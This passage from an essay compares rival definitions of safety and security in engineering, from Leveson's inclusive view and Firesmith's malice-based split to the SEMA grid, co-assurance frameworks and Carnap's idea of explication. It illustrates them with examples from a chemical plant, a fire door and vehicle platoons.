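Security engineers instead use a *message authentication code*, which is also a short number sent with the message, but the sensor calculates it from the message and a secret key that only the sensor and the control room hold. If noise changes the reading, the code will almost certainly no longer match. An intruder without the key has to guess the right code.

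The length of the code matters in a way that the checksum's did not, because an intruder can keep guessing. With 32 bits, each guess has one chance in 4.3 billion, the same odds as for noise, but at a thousand attempts a second an intruder could try every possible code in about 50 days. A probability that is more than low enough for random errors can therefore be far too high when an intruder chooses how often to try. With 128 bits, the same search would take around 10²⁸ years.

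Supporters of the inclusive view can accept all of this. The keyed code catches accidental corruption as well as forgery, so the company needs only one control. Similarly, Leveson's mechanical limiter caps a centrifuge's speed no matter who or what ordered the increase. Her procedure would also lead analysts to the false valve reading before anyone asked where it came from.

This reply is limited because a designer chooses the keyed code over the checksum only after thinking of an attacker, and the figures for noise give no reason to think of one. According to Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, safety engineering has traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, and it took events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet to change this. Leveson's extra question about adversaries can prompt a team to consider an attacker, but only if the team remembers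 to ask it and somebody knows enough to answer.

The stronger control does not cover every accident to the message either. The safety toolbox that Lin and colleagues describe includes error-correcting codes, which let the receiver repair a damaged message. A keyed code only lets the control room reject it, so on a very noisy line the operator might see no readings at all. An intruder can also record a genuine "valve closed" reading with its valid code and send it again when the valve is open, unless the engineers have added a counter or a time to each message. Dealing with noisy lines and replayed messages requires knowledge that may well belong to different people. This is a good argument for separate expertise, but a weaker one for separate definitions.

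### Intent, malice and the bypassed guard

Supporters of the exclusive position disagree on where safety ends and security begins. Donald Firesmith, then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguished the two by the cause of harm. *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering* (Firesmith, 2003) defines safety as the degree to which a system prevents, detects and reacts to accidental harm, and defines security the same way but for malicious harm.

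Firesmith acknowledges that in common English "safe" means safe from both accidents and malice, and that many definitions of security include accidental harm. He uses both words more narrowly because he is building a classification of system qualities and wants each harm to have one place in it. He narrows "availability" too. A power cut and an attacker who floods a network with traffic both make a service unavailable, but Firesmith reserves "availability" for the power cut and creates a separate quality, "availability protection", for the attack. A frozen control-room screen falls under one or the other depending on whether an accident or an attack froze it.

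Firesmith defines safety and security separately, but he thinks that their similarities greatly outweigh their differences. He calls them two sides of the same coin, a phrase that Leveson later used as the title of her case for the inclusive definition. In his scheme, the main difference between a threat and a hazard is that a threat involves an attacker. He proposes a parent quality called "defensibility", with "incident" covering accidents and attacks and "danger" covering hazards and threats, so that engineers could use one process for all of them. He also keeps a third quality, survivability, for essential services that must continue after an accident or an attack. An engineer can therefore accept his definitions and still analyse accidents and attacks together.

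Firesmith's classification also shows how two exclusive definitions can leave out a harm. Safety engineers protected the environment, but by definition only from accidents, and in 2003 it did not seem to him that security engineers, who dealt with malice, had the job of protecting it. Nobody was clearly responsible for deliberate pollution, although he thought terrorism might change this.

Firesmith chose the word "malicious" carefully, and a common kind of workplace injury shows why "intentional" would have been worse. A factory press has a switch that stops the machine whenever its guard is open. A worker tapes down the switch to clear jams without waiting for a restart, and the press crushes his hand. Like the night-shift operator who switched off the alarm, he acted on purpose but meant no harm. A definition that used "intentional" would make his injury a security matter.

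Jore prefers malice to intent as the dividing line because safety researchers study intentional acts too. The remedies support her, because malice separates people who will cooperate with a good control from people who will try to get round it, which is the difference that mattered in the checksum example. The company can ask the worker why he taped the switch, and if it fits a guard that resets faster, he no longer has a reason to defeat it. Somebody who wanted to injure a colleague would look for another way, however fast the guard reset. Lin and colleagues define the boundary by intent but also describe safety as dealing with "non-malicious" failures, as though intentional and malicious meant the same thing, whereas the worker at the press acted intentionally but without malice.

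Jore defines security as the ability, real or perceived, to prepare for, adjust to, resist and recover from dangers and crises that people cause through "deliberate, intentional, and malicious acts", such as terrorism, sabotage, organised crime and hacking. The definition covers recovery as well as prevention, and it includes how secure people feel. Jore does not think it makes security a science of its own. Researchers would first have to settle which concepts and theories belong to the field, which parts of society it covers and how it relates to other disciplines.

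Malice is hard to define. If an act is malicious only when its purpose is to harm, much theft is not malicious. The thief who copies the plant's recipe wants to sell it and may have no feelings about the plant. Jore's list includes organised crime, so by malice she must mean something wider, such as seeking a gain at someone else's expense.

Firesmith expects readers to find "malicious" too strong and suggests that they take it to mean harm that is both unauthorised and intentional. One of his examples is an employee who browses the web on a company computer against company policy. This employee means no harm. If he still counts as malicious, it is difficult to exclude the worker who taped the switch, since he also broke a rule on purpose. The taping was intentional but the crushed hand was not, so the case belongs to safety, where Jore's argument puts it, only if "intentional" describes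 the harm rather than the act.

A curious intruder is harder to classify. Suppose someone breaks into the plant's network just to look around and opens a valve by mistake, causing a spill. He meant no harm, so by the test of malice the spill is an accident. Yet the passwords and network barriers that would have kept him out are security measures. Malice separates safety measures from security measures better than intent does, but not perfectly.

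Firesmith says that an accident can also leave a weakness that attackers exploit, and that the consequences then belong to security. Similarly, an attack can create a hazard that later causes an accident. For example, a storm might cut the power to the plant's alarms and let thieves in, or a thief might damage a relief valve, causing a vessel to burst a month later. Under Firesmith's definitions, investigators would have to classify each step separately instead of giving the whole sequence one label.

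### The direction in which harm travels

The second way to separate safety from security is by the direction of harm, regardless of motive. Safety covers harm that the system does to its environment, and security covers harm that the environment does to the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this the classical sense of the words. An engineer can apply this test while designing the plant, without guessing what anyone will want to do to it.

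This test gives very different results from the test of malice. A storm that wrecks the control room is a security matter, because the environment has harmed the system. If a saboteur makes the plant poison its neighbours, the system has harmed its environment, so that is a safety failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the second result. They want safety analysts to consider harm that starts outside the system, for instance with "rogue users", as well as harm that starts with faults inside it. They are closer to Leveson than to Firesmith here, since they also hold that attacks can cause safety failures. They still separate safety from security by who or what is harmed.

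Zhao recommends the test as a concise way to see the difference, though not as a complete definition, and describes the two directions as a loop. A security event can become a safety accident, as when a cyberattack disables a train's brakes. Safety measures can also give attackers a way in, such as a port for remote diagnosis or a password for emergency maintenance. Zhao answers the objection that things this entangled don't need separate names with a comparison to medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are also entangled and doctors still need a word for each. This is a fair defence of having two words, but it doesn't show that each event belongs under only one, since the explosion after the faked valve reading belonged under both.

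The result of this test depends on the system boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby warn engineers against drawing it too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm alone, because the people who run a service are part of the wider system and can damage it through malice or error. But moving the boundary can change how an act is classified. If the system is only the machinery, an operator with a grudge who wrecks the plant is part of the environment, and his act is a security matter. If the system includes its staff, it has harmed itself, and neither definition applies.

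The choice of system boundary also explains why Leveson appears to contradict Bloomfield and Rushby. She places hazards strictly inside the system, while they place all hazards in the environment. Their example of a system is an autopilot, and they count the rest of the aircraft as part of its environment. Leveson's system is the whole aircraft. A sudden dive is outside the autopilot but inside the aircraft, so both descriptions can be correct.

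### Direct harm and harm that others must complete

In an older proposal, *On the Meaning of Safety and Security*, Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992) distinguish safety from security by how a failure leads to harm. They describe a safety-critical system as one whose failure could harm people immediately and directly. When a security-critical system fails, the failure enables other people to do harm, or makes them better able to do it.

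At the plant, the device that stops the pump when the tank is full is safety-critical in this sense, because the tank overflows if the device fails. The computer that stores the staff's passwords is security-critical. If it fails and the passwords leak, the level in the tank doesn't change, and nothing further happens until somebody uses one of the passwords.

Burns, McDermid and Dobson also distinguish two degrees of harm: absolute harm, such as a death, and relative harm, which leaves the victim worse off compared with someone else, as when a rival learns the recipe. A system is safety-critical if its failure could be enough to cause absolute harm, and security-critical if its failure could be enough to cause relative harm but never absolute harm, so no system can be both in the same context. The pump's cut-off device is still safety-critical no matter who forged the reading that disabled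 it, because the definition depends on what the device's failure can do.

The causal part of this proposal accounts for the interval between the leak and the harm, which the definitions based on malice and direction leave out. The company can use that interval to change the passwords if it knows about the leak, but there is no fire or injury to alert it. This helps to explain why detection matters so much in security.

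But an accident may also do no harm until another person acts. Vapour leaking from a failed tank may hurt nobody until a car on the public road ignites it. The leak has enabled the driver to cause an explosion, though he doesn't know it, so on a literal reading of the definition the failed tank is a security problem. The definition could avoid this result by requiring the other person to act deliberately, but it would then depend on intent after all, at least for the last step. It could instead count the leak as the direct cause because the spark is so ordinary, but people will disagree about how ordinary a later event has to be.

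### The SEMA grid

Specialists who disagree about causes and directions can use the same word for a long time before they notice that they mean different things. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) set out to prevent this in critical infrastructure, where engineers from several fields have to work together. They reviewed existing definitions, identified the main distinctions behind them and arranged these in a grid that a team can use to show what each member means by "safety" and "security". They argue that clearing up misunderstandings early saves time and money and makes it less likely that a risk is left unaddressed.

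One axis of the grid separates malicious from accidental causes. The other shows where the harm starts and what it affects. It includes the two directions that Bloomfield and Rushby use and a third, in which a system harms itself. The following table gives examples from the chemical plant for all six combinations.

| Direction of harm | Malicious cause | Accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to system | An intruder wipes the control computers | A river floods the server room |
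| System to environment | A saboteur makes the plant release toxic gas over the town | The tank overflows and the fire spreads to nearby houses |
| System to itself | An operator with a grudge overheats a reactor and ruins it | A corroded pipe bursts and wrecks the pump beside it |

Firesmith's definitions divide this table by column, with security on the left and safety on the right. Bloomfield and Rushby divide it by row, calling the first row security and the second safety, and leaving the third unnamed. The IAEA's nuclear glossary combines the two. Its definition of security covers the malicious column, and its definition of safety covers mainly the second row. Sabotage that releases radiation is in the cell where that column and row cross.

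Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied the grid to electricity networks, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found that the definitions were inconsistent and overlapped. Electrical engineers, for example, commonly call a network secure if it can withstand the sudden loss of a line or a generator. Either a falling tree or a saboteur can cause that loss, so this meaning of security includes the accidental column, which Firesmith would call safety.

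Other researchers have read the grid as a pair of definitions. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, report that the grid limits safety to one direction, from system to environment, while security covers all three. If security also requires malice and safety requires an accident, the flooded server room and the burst pipe fall under neither. A company that divided its work by these definitions would have to assign its flood defences and corroded pipes to someone else.

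The grid has no place for acts that are deliberate but not malicious. The worker who taped down the switch would have to go in the accidental column, even though he acted deliberately. The grid also leaves out the distinctions Burns, McDermid and Dobson draw, since neither axis shows whether a failure does harm directly or how serious the harm is. Its users can therefore agree on which cell an event belongs in and still disagree about whether it matters.

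### Six events under four definitions

The differences are easiest to see by applying each definition to the same events. The next table does this for six events, and the labels depend on the following details. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges and harmed nobody outside the plant. The storm floods a control room. In the data theft, someone copies the recipe, with no physical effect. The worker at the press injures only himself. The pilot crashes an airliner on purpose, as a Germanwings pilot did in 2015. The software bug makes a centrifuge spin too fast and break, with no intruder involved.

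The "intent" column shows whether somebody acted on purpose, and the "malice" column shows whether somebody meant harm or sought a gain at another's expense. The last column is based only on the causal part of the 1992 proposal, because people could disagree about whether a wrecked machine is an absolute or a relative harm.

| Event | Intent | Malice | Direction of harm | Causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
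| Stuxnet | Security | Security | Security | Security for the breached computers, safety for the motor controls |
| Storm | Safety | Safety | Security | Safety |
| Data theft | Security | Security | Security | Security |
| Bypassed guard | Security | Safety | Safety if the system is the press alone, neither if it includes the worker | Safety |
| Pilot's deliberate crash | Security | Security | Safety if the system includes the pilot, both if it does not | Safety |
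| Software bug | Safety | Safety | Neither | Safety |

The data theft is the only event with the same label in every column. It is also the event most likely to be left out before anyone applies a definition, because a company that counts only injuries and physical damage would not count it as a loss.

The bypassed guard is a security matter only under the definition based on intent. The storm is one only under the definition based on direction. Managers of information security already plan for floods, so treating a storm as a security matter is less odd than it may seem. Under the definition based on direction, the software bug is neither a safety nor a security matter, because the centrifuge damaged only itself. The same is true of the worker's injury if he counts as part of the system. An engineer who used only this definition could not classify some of the most ordinary industrial accidents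 as either.

Stuxnet and the software bug can do the same damage to a rotor. Definitions based on intent or malice make Stuxnet a security problem and the bug a safety problem. The causal definition partly groups them together, because in both cases the motor controls failed and that failure directly broke the machine. Leveson would approve of this result, but she does not need the causal definition to reach it, because her own definition already treats both events as safety matters.

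The pilot's crash is the most awkward case for supporters of separate definitions. He can plan around every safeguard he knows about, so the argument that attackers adapt applies fully to him. Yet his act can count as a matter of safety alone under the definition based on direction, and does under the causal definition. Anyone who separates the two fields because attackers adapt therefore has good reason to distinguish them by malice, even though they must then decide what malice means.

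## The middle position, in which two separate analyses are coordinated

Safety and security measures often act on the same equipment, and one can undo the other. At the chemical plant, safety engineers might make the inlet pump stop whenever the level sensor goes silent, because nobody can then tell how full the tank is. An intruder who wants to halt production then only has to silence the sensor. Many systems in rail transport and power generation stop like this when something fails, and Netkachova and Bloomfield note in *Security Informed Safety* that this makes them relatively easy for attackers to put out of service.

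People who hold the middle position conclude that safety and security engineers have to plan their measures together. They would still keep two analyses, because finding out how a sensor fails takes different knowledge from finding out how an intruder could stop it from reporting.

In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements*, Eames and Moffett (1999) took this view early and used the requirements for an air traffic control system to show what goes wrong when the two teams work independently. They name four main obstacles to bringing the work together: the teams use different models of the system, document their analyses differently and follow isolated processes, and their requirements affect one another. At the plant, the safety team's diagram might show the tank, the pump and the valve, while the security team's shows the network and its user accounts. The level sensor would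 be a measuring instrument in the first diagram and a device with a network address in the second.

Eames and Moffett nevertheless concluded that it is inappropriate "in the majority of situations" to unify the two kinds of risk analysis, and that the value lies in harmonising techniques from each field (quoted in *TOMSAC*, Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues, 2024).

A merged analysis could leave engineers understanding the system less well. To fit a worn valve and an intruder into the same table, analysts may drop details specific to each, such as the valve's failure rate or the intruder's freedom to try again. Merging could also hide conflicts. Separate safety and security teams that want opposite things from a pump will argue about it, whereas a single analyst may decide alone without recording that there was a choice.

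However, keeping the analyses apart does not guarantee that anyone resolves the conflicts. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey by Kavallieratos and colleagues of 68 methods for handling safety and security together. Of the 68, 31 merge the two processes and 37 connect separate ones. The survey found that 49 methods do not deal with resolving conflicts. At least 18 of those must keep the processes separate, since only 31 methods merge them.

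### Four ways in which requirements interact

In 2010, Piètre-Cambacédès, who co-authored the SEMA grid, distinguished four relations between safety and security requirements. Many later methods use these four relations.

In a *conditional dependency*, engineers cannot meet one requirement without meeting the other. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues describe a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive close together while the lead vehicle sends the others the speed and distance to keep. If someone alters these messages, the vehicles behind may collide, so they are safe only if they can distinguish genuine messages from forged ones. Security can also depend on safety. A burglar alarm, for example, stops working if a fire burns through its power cable.

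*Mutual reinforcement* means that safety and security measures help each other. Some programming languages do not define what happens when a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing. The program may crash by accident, and Menon and Vidalis note in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that attackers can exploit the same kind of error on mobile phones. Removing the error makes the software both safer and more secure. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that the help does not always go both ways. A fence that keeps thieves out of a plant also keeps children away from its tanks, but a relief valve does nothing to stop thieves.

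*Independence* means that the requirements do not interact. For example, the size of a tank's relief valve does not affect how the company encrypts its recipe. Kolb and colleagues require statistical independence, where the chance of two events happening together is the product of their separate chances, and also require that neither event reinforces the other. The second condition is needed because the plant's high-level alarm and pump cut-off may fail independently, but if the tank overflows only when both have failed, repairing either one prevents the overflow.

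The fourth relation is *antagonism*, in which the requirements or measures conflict. Menon and Vidalis list many examples. Security engineers want to install a software patch as soon as it is available, but safety engineers have to recheck the patched software before they can rely on it. After an attack, security staff may want to isolate the affected computer and study it, while the rest of the plant needs that computer in order to shut down gradually.

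### A door that must open in a fire

The usual textbook example of antagonism is a door. Suppose the plant's control building has a single exit. Locking it keeps intruders out but traps the people inside during a fire. Kolb and colleagues surveyed fourteen modelling methods and, where they could, used each one to describe such a door.

In a fault tree, the door gives two combinations of events that lead to a loss:

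- fire *and* door locked: someone is trapped
- intruder *and* door not locked: the intruder gets in

Whichever state the door is in, one of the two combinations needs only one more event. Ordinary fault trees cannot express this because they combine failures using only "and" and "or", and the second line needs "not". Several of the methods Kolb and colleagues examined also lack "not", although it would be easy to add.

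Some invented figures show how a merged analysis could hide the conflict. Suppose a building has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire while someone is inside, and a 20 in 1,000 chance that an intruder tries the door. If the door is always unlocked, nobody is trapped but the intruder gets in. If it is always locked, the intruder is kept out but anyone inside during a fire is trapped. An analyst who counts both outcomes as a single event called "protection fails" will report that locking the door cuts the yearly chance of failure from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The combined figure doesn't show that the remaining risk is of a person trapped in a fire, or that the lock created it.

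Kolb and colleagues make this criticism of methods that mix failures and attacks freely, since analysts cannot use them to study trade-offs. But the problem comes from adding the two losses together, which a joint analysis does not have to do. Some of the methods in the survey let analysts put accidental and deliberate causes in one model and still give it two end points. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* describes using one model to choose between conflicting requirements, whether the risks are accidental or malicious.

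The next table shows how each definition would record the conflict, for a fire that starts inside the building.

| Definition | Person trapped by the fire | Intruder walks in | Where the conflict appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Safety | Safety | Between two safety constraints on one lock |
| Exclusive, by malice | Safety after an accident, security after arson | Security | Between the two fields, or within security after arson |
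| Exclusive, by direction of harm | Safety if the occupants are outside the system, neither if they are part of it | Security | Between the two fields, or nowhere |
| Middle | Safety | Security | In a record the two teams make when they compare requirements |

The row for malice has an odd result. If the fire was arson, the disagreement between two departments becomes a problem for only one of them, even though the lock and the people behind it are the same as in an accidental fire.

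An inclusive analysis can show the conflict clearly. In STPA, locking the door is an unsafe control action if there is a fire, and so is leaving it unlocked if there is an intruder. Both losses therefore trace back to the same control. However, the stakeholders must have listed both losses, and somebody has to notice that the two entries conflict. Kolb and colleagues find that STAMP is not designed to express such relations, although an analysis based on it may reveal them. The contradiction is obvious for one door, but in a full study of the plant, hundreds of other entries might separate the two.

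Kolb and colleagues also modelled the door with a stricter method that depends less on the analyst's attention. They used Event-B, a mathematical language for proving that a design obeys its rules. One rule requires the door to be open during a fire, and another requires it to be shut during a burglary. Both rules can hold only if fires and burglaries never happen together, an assumption they call unrealistic.

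An intruder can make that assumption false by making the two events coincide. Many electronically controlled doors unlock when the fire alarm sounds, so he can set off the alarm and walk in. Someone thinking only of accidents might still accept the assumption, because with the figures above, and if the events are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 50,000, and in the same hour it is far smaller. The host of *Fire Science Show (2024)*, a podcast on fire engineering, says fire engineers do not design their systems for attackers who use fire as a decoy.

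The conflict arises partly from treating the door as either locked or unlocked. Many exits have a bar that opens them from the inside while they stay locked from the outside. This usually satisfies both requirements, because the occupants want to get out and the intruder wants to get in. It does not help firefighters who need to enter, or stop an accomplice inside from opening the door.

Menon and Vidalis suggest handling the remaining conflicts through *defence in depth*, the use of several overlapping protections. Engineers settle a conflict in favour of either safety or security, then add another layer to protect the other. For example, the plant could let its outer door unlock in a fire but keep the unoccupied room with the recipe server locked.

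Aircraft cockpits have a harder version of the problem. The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* explains that crew outside the cockpit can enter a code on a keypad, but the pilot inside has to confirm the request. This protects against a hijacker who has forced someone to reveal the code. In the 2015 crash, the co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out. The two requirements in the textbook example don't cover this case, because they assume that the dangerous person is outside the door.

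### Separate work with set meeting points

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, propose the Safety-Security Assurance Framework as a way to organise the middle position. *Assurance* is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe or secure enough. In the framework, the safety and security teams keep their own methods and experts, and exchange information about risk at agreed "synchronisation points".

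Their case against merging the analyses is largely practical. Several major security patches can come out before a combined analysis is finished, so engineers may be unable to repeat the whole analysis for each one. Security teams also tend to be much smaller than safety teams, and their members cannot attend every joint workshop. Specialists who judge how a measure affects the other field may be overconfident, because they don't know what they are missing.

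To give the teams something in common, Johnson and Kelly took a set of principles for assuring safe software and reworded them for security. The security version requires engineers to do the following:

- define requirements that address the software's contribution to vulnerabilities
- preserve the purpose of those requirements when breaking them into detailed ones
- satisfy the requirements
- identify and reduce any vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces
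- seek more confidence where the software contributes more to the risk

The two teams' arguments then have matching parts, even though the evidence in them differs.

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), divides the technical side of the framework into five steps. The teams first agree on goals, vocabulary and synchronisation points. They then model each field's process, model each field's argument, link the results and update the links as things change. At the plant, the security team might find that the control room accepts level readings without checking their source. A link would lead from that finding to the safety team's claim that operators always see the true level, so the safety engineers would know which claim to re-examine. Johnson's case studies, one of them on an insulin pump, evaluate the framework only partially. They suggest that it is of some use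 for building such links and finding organisational gaps, but they do not show that coordinated teams prevent more losses than a merged team would.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' method for cars is more prescriptive. It has seven synchronisation points, from a first meeting on roles and responsibilities to an agreement on requirements for production, maintenance and disposal. In between, the security team sends its proposed measures to the safety team, which marks any that might violate a safety requirement. The safety team sends its own measures in return, and the two teams meet to settle the conflicts. The method uses 26 tables during design and development.

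Applied to a platoon, the method identifies encryption as a source of conflict, because encrypting and decrypting messages takes time and a late message can delay braking. One remedy that Sabaliauskaite and colleagues mention is to send safety-critical data immediately and apply more thorough security measures to the rest. That would be risky if it weakened the protection of braking messages, which an attacker would most want to forge. A braking message does not need to be secret, but the receiving vehicles need to know who sent it. The teams could therefore drop the encryption and keep a message authentication code, although checking the code also takes some time. A table can show the conflict, but finding this solution requires someone who knows the difference between secrecy and authenticity.

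ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for their cybersecurity, both require companies to set up communication channels between safety and security. *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*, published by WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, covers subjects that concern both fields, including staff training, IT systems and escape routes. All three documents treat safety and security as separate fields to be coordinated. Zhao (2026) likewise argues that engineers should first separate the two concepts and then study how they affect each other.

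### How an attack can defeat a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Netkachova and Bloomfield regard a safety case as incomplete if it does not consider security. In their approach, *security-informed safety*, engineers check whether an attack could make any claim in the argument false.

Engineers might argue in the plant's safety case that the tank will not overflow because the high-level alarm and the pump cut-off would both have to fail. If each fails on 1 in 100 occasions, and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000. But if technicians adjust both devices from the same laptop, an intruder who controls it can disable both at once, so the 1 in 10,000 figure does not apply to such an attack. The failure records would not show this, because neither device has failed in that way before.

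Netkachova and Bloomfield expect security concerns to cast doubt on the independence of safety barriers in this way, and also on claims about suppliers and how long equipment will remain fit for use. Claims about how long equipment will last can become false even if the plant stays the same, because attackers improve. Attackers can also reach the barriers themselves. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, cites the first reported cyberattack on a safety instrumented system, a type of controller that brings a plant to a safe state when it detects danger.

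Alleged attacks need evidence too. In 2013, Hugo Teso claimed that he could take control of an aircraft with an Android phone, and he demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield say a proper analysis would help to rebut his claim by showing that the simulation did not realistically represent certified flight systems.

Netkachova and Bloomfield separate safety from security by the direction of harm, although the approach's slogan, "if it's not secure, it's not safe", sounds like the inclusive position. Zhao takes the slogan to mean that a security problem can defeat a safety argument without becoming a safety problem. Leveson would instead call the intruder with the laptop one more causal scenario. Under either view, the plant's engineers would examine the laptop.

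They differ more over losses that involve no physical harm. The theft of the recipe does not defeat any claim about the tank, so the company needs a separate security analysis for it. Johnson and Kelly criticise earlier work for concentrating on one of the two properties, and give security-informed safety as an example. Even security-informed safety has been difficult in the vehicle industry. A British code of practice, PAS 11281, deals with security risks that could compromise the safety of connected vehicles. According to the University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, current autonomous vehicles generally do not address the subject explicitly, and the industry will find the code challenging.

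### Late meetings and gaps between teams

Supporters of the inclusive view can reply that coordination comes too late. Johnson and Kelly themselves warn that teams working in isolation discover conflicts when changes have become expensive. The plant's safety team might choose a lock that releases on a fire alarm, while the security team approves an alarm button in the public lobby. If the teams don't discuss these choices until after installation, one of them has to replace its equipment. A single team considering both losses could have seen the problem before buying anything.

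Early synchronisation points address much of this objection. The first of Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' seven meetings takes place before the risk assessment, and in the second the teams compare their goals before either has chosen its measures. But the meetings help only if companies hold them. A 2018 survey of the European car industry by Huber and colleagues, which Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite, found that most organisations did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affected each other, although they understood how the fields differed. The survey predates ISO/SAE 21434, so it cannot show whether the channels required by the standard have helped.

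Gaps are harder to fix than delays because two teams can compare only what at least one of them has written down. Deliberate pollution, which Firesmith thought did not clearly belong to either field, might appear on neither team's list. At the second meeting in Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' method, the developers, safety engineers and security engineers check that their goals protect every important asset. This check would catch pollution of the river beside the plant only if somebody had listed the river as an asset. An inclusive team could also forget the river, but it could not leave it out on the grounds that another department was responsible.

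The two positions are most alike when separate teams first agree on one list of losses and one diagram of the system. Those teams have then done much of the early work of STPA together, and Leveson's team would also need a network specialist by the last step. The remaining dispute is whether engineers should work out the dangerous states and commands once, for all causes, or separately in each field.

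Johnson and Kelly's point about security patches also counts against their own framework. If patches appear faster than a team can repeat a combined analysis, some will appear between synchronisation points. The security team then has to recognise when a patch affects a safety claim and tell the safety team before the next synchronisation point, which requires some knowledge of both fields.

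## Whether definitions are free choices to be judged by their results

Leveson opens her chapter by explaining why she chooses the inclusive definition. She writes that there is "no right or wrong definition", only the one people choose to use. A narrow definition can remove any overlap between safety and security, but it may also limit the solutions engineers consider.

Leveson claims that definitions are neither right nor wrong, that people should judge them by their usefulness, and that the inclusive definition is more useful. Firesmith could accept the first two claims and reject the third, since he narrowed "safety" and "security" because he wanted a classification that engineers could use.

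### Reporting a meaning, fixing one and improving one

Whether a definition can be wrong depends on what its author is trying to do. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, lists seven kinds of definition, two of which are especially relevant to Leveson's argument. A *lexical* definition reports how people use a word, so a dictionary that defined a valve as a kind of pump would be wrong. A *stipulative* definition states how the writer will use a word. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The act of defining* (2015) explains that someone who stipulates a meaning is not claiming that anybody else uses the word that way. If the plant's manual says that "the tank" means tank 4, the plant's other tanks don't make that definition wrong.

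Leveson is correct that a stipulated definition is neither right nor wrong. But she also makes claims about how terms are used, and those can be mistaken. For example, she reports that safety engineers define hazards as states of the system, but under the ISO/IEC guide for standards writers, the flammable liquid is a hazard even while it is still in the tank. Leveson can recommend her usage, but that doesn't make it the convention of the whole field.

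A stipulation also proves little about the concept people had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell tried to derive the principles of arithmetic from definitions, using only the laws of logic. Their definitions had to express what arithmetical concepts already meant, because a derivation that gave "number" a new meaning would have shown nothing about numbers. Similarly, Leveson can make security part of safety by stipulation, but this doesn't show that engineers who separate the two have misunderstood either one.

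Freely choosing a definition causes trouble when the public asks a question. Suppose a neighbour asks whether the plant is safe, and the company says yes, meaning only that an accident is unlikely to kill anyone. If the neighbour was worried about intruders or the river, the company has not answered her. The philosopher Niklas Möller makes this objection to technical definitions of risk, which can be consistent but still not address what people are asking about.

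Many useful definitions fall between reporting an existing meaning and inventing a new one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves the same purpose better. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the systematic study of explication is usually dated to Carnap's 1950 book, although Johann Heinrich Lambert had described several of its main components more than 170 years earlier. Lambert thought that analysing the existing concept was necessary preparation but never the goal.

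Leveson's definition is easiest to defend as an explication. She keeps the familiar word and much of its meaning, but changes what it covers so that engineers can prevent more losses. Carnap would have agreed with her that such a proposal is not simply right or wrong. He judged explications by whether they were satisfactory, which he thought depended on more than usefulness.

### How people use the words

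In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied what people already mean by these words. They coded the words and grammar around the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure" in everyday texts. Max Boholm's thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, identifies their source as the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of written and spoken language.

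Boholm and his colleagues found that "safety", "security", "safe" and "secure" have so many senses that they think it would be extremely difficult to give any of them a single definition. "Safety" and "security" were partly synonymous, and specialists' distinctions between them only partly matched everyday usage. Firesmith therefore cannot claim that ordinary speakers keep safety and security apart, nor can Leveson claim that they treat security as a kind of safety.

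People also often describe things as "safer" or "more secure", which Boholm and colleagues take as evidence against treating safety as all or nothing. Leveson's phrase "freedom from losses" sounds absolute, and on a strict reading no car is safe, because any car can crash. She can reply that freedom from losses is a goal, and that one plant can come closer to it than another. The comparisons don't rule out an absolute meaning, since people say that one glass is fuller than another although a glass cannot be more than full.

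Specialists usually give "risk" a numerical meaning that it seldom has in everyday language. An engineer who tells a plant's neighbours that the risk is one in a million a year may therefore be using the word differently from them, even if everyone accepts the figure.

Blokland and Reniers (2020) are more hopeful about a shared meaning. They think people's intuitive understanding of risk, safety, and security is universal up to a point, and they propose a common foundation for safety and security science in which people's objectives are central. This proposal is compatible with the language study, because specialists can agree on a meaning that the general public has never used. But the study suggests that they would have to teach that meaning rather than assume people already share it.

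### Carnap's four tests

According to Carnap, the new concept in an explication should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, and its rules of use should be exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general truths, such as scientific laws. Finally, it should be as simple as the other requirements allow.

His example was the word "fish", which people once used for nearly any animal that lived in water, including whales, though such animals have little else in common. Zoologists found that they could say much more about cold-blooded vertebrates that keep their gills throughout life, so they adopted a narrower concept that left out whales. The new concept was somewhat less similar to ordinary usage but much more fruitful.

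In that example the narrower concept was the more fruitful one, so Leveson cannot assume that a broader definition is more useful just because it includes more. But the best concept depends on what it is used for. A shipping company that wants to avoid collisions with large animals has good reason to group whales with basking sharks.

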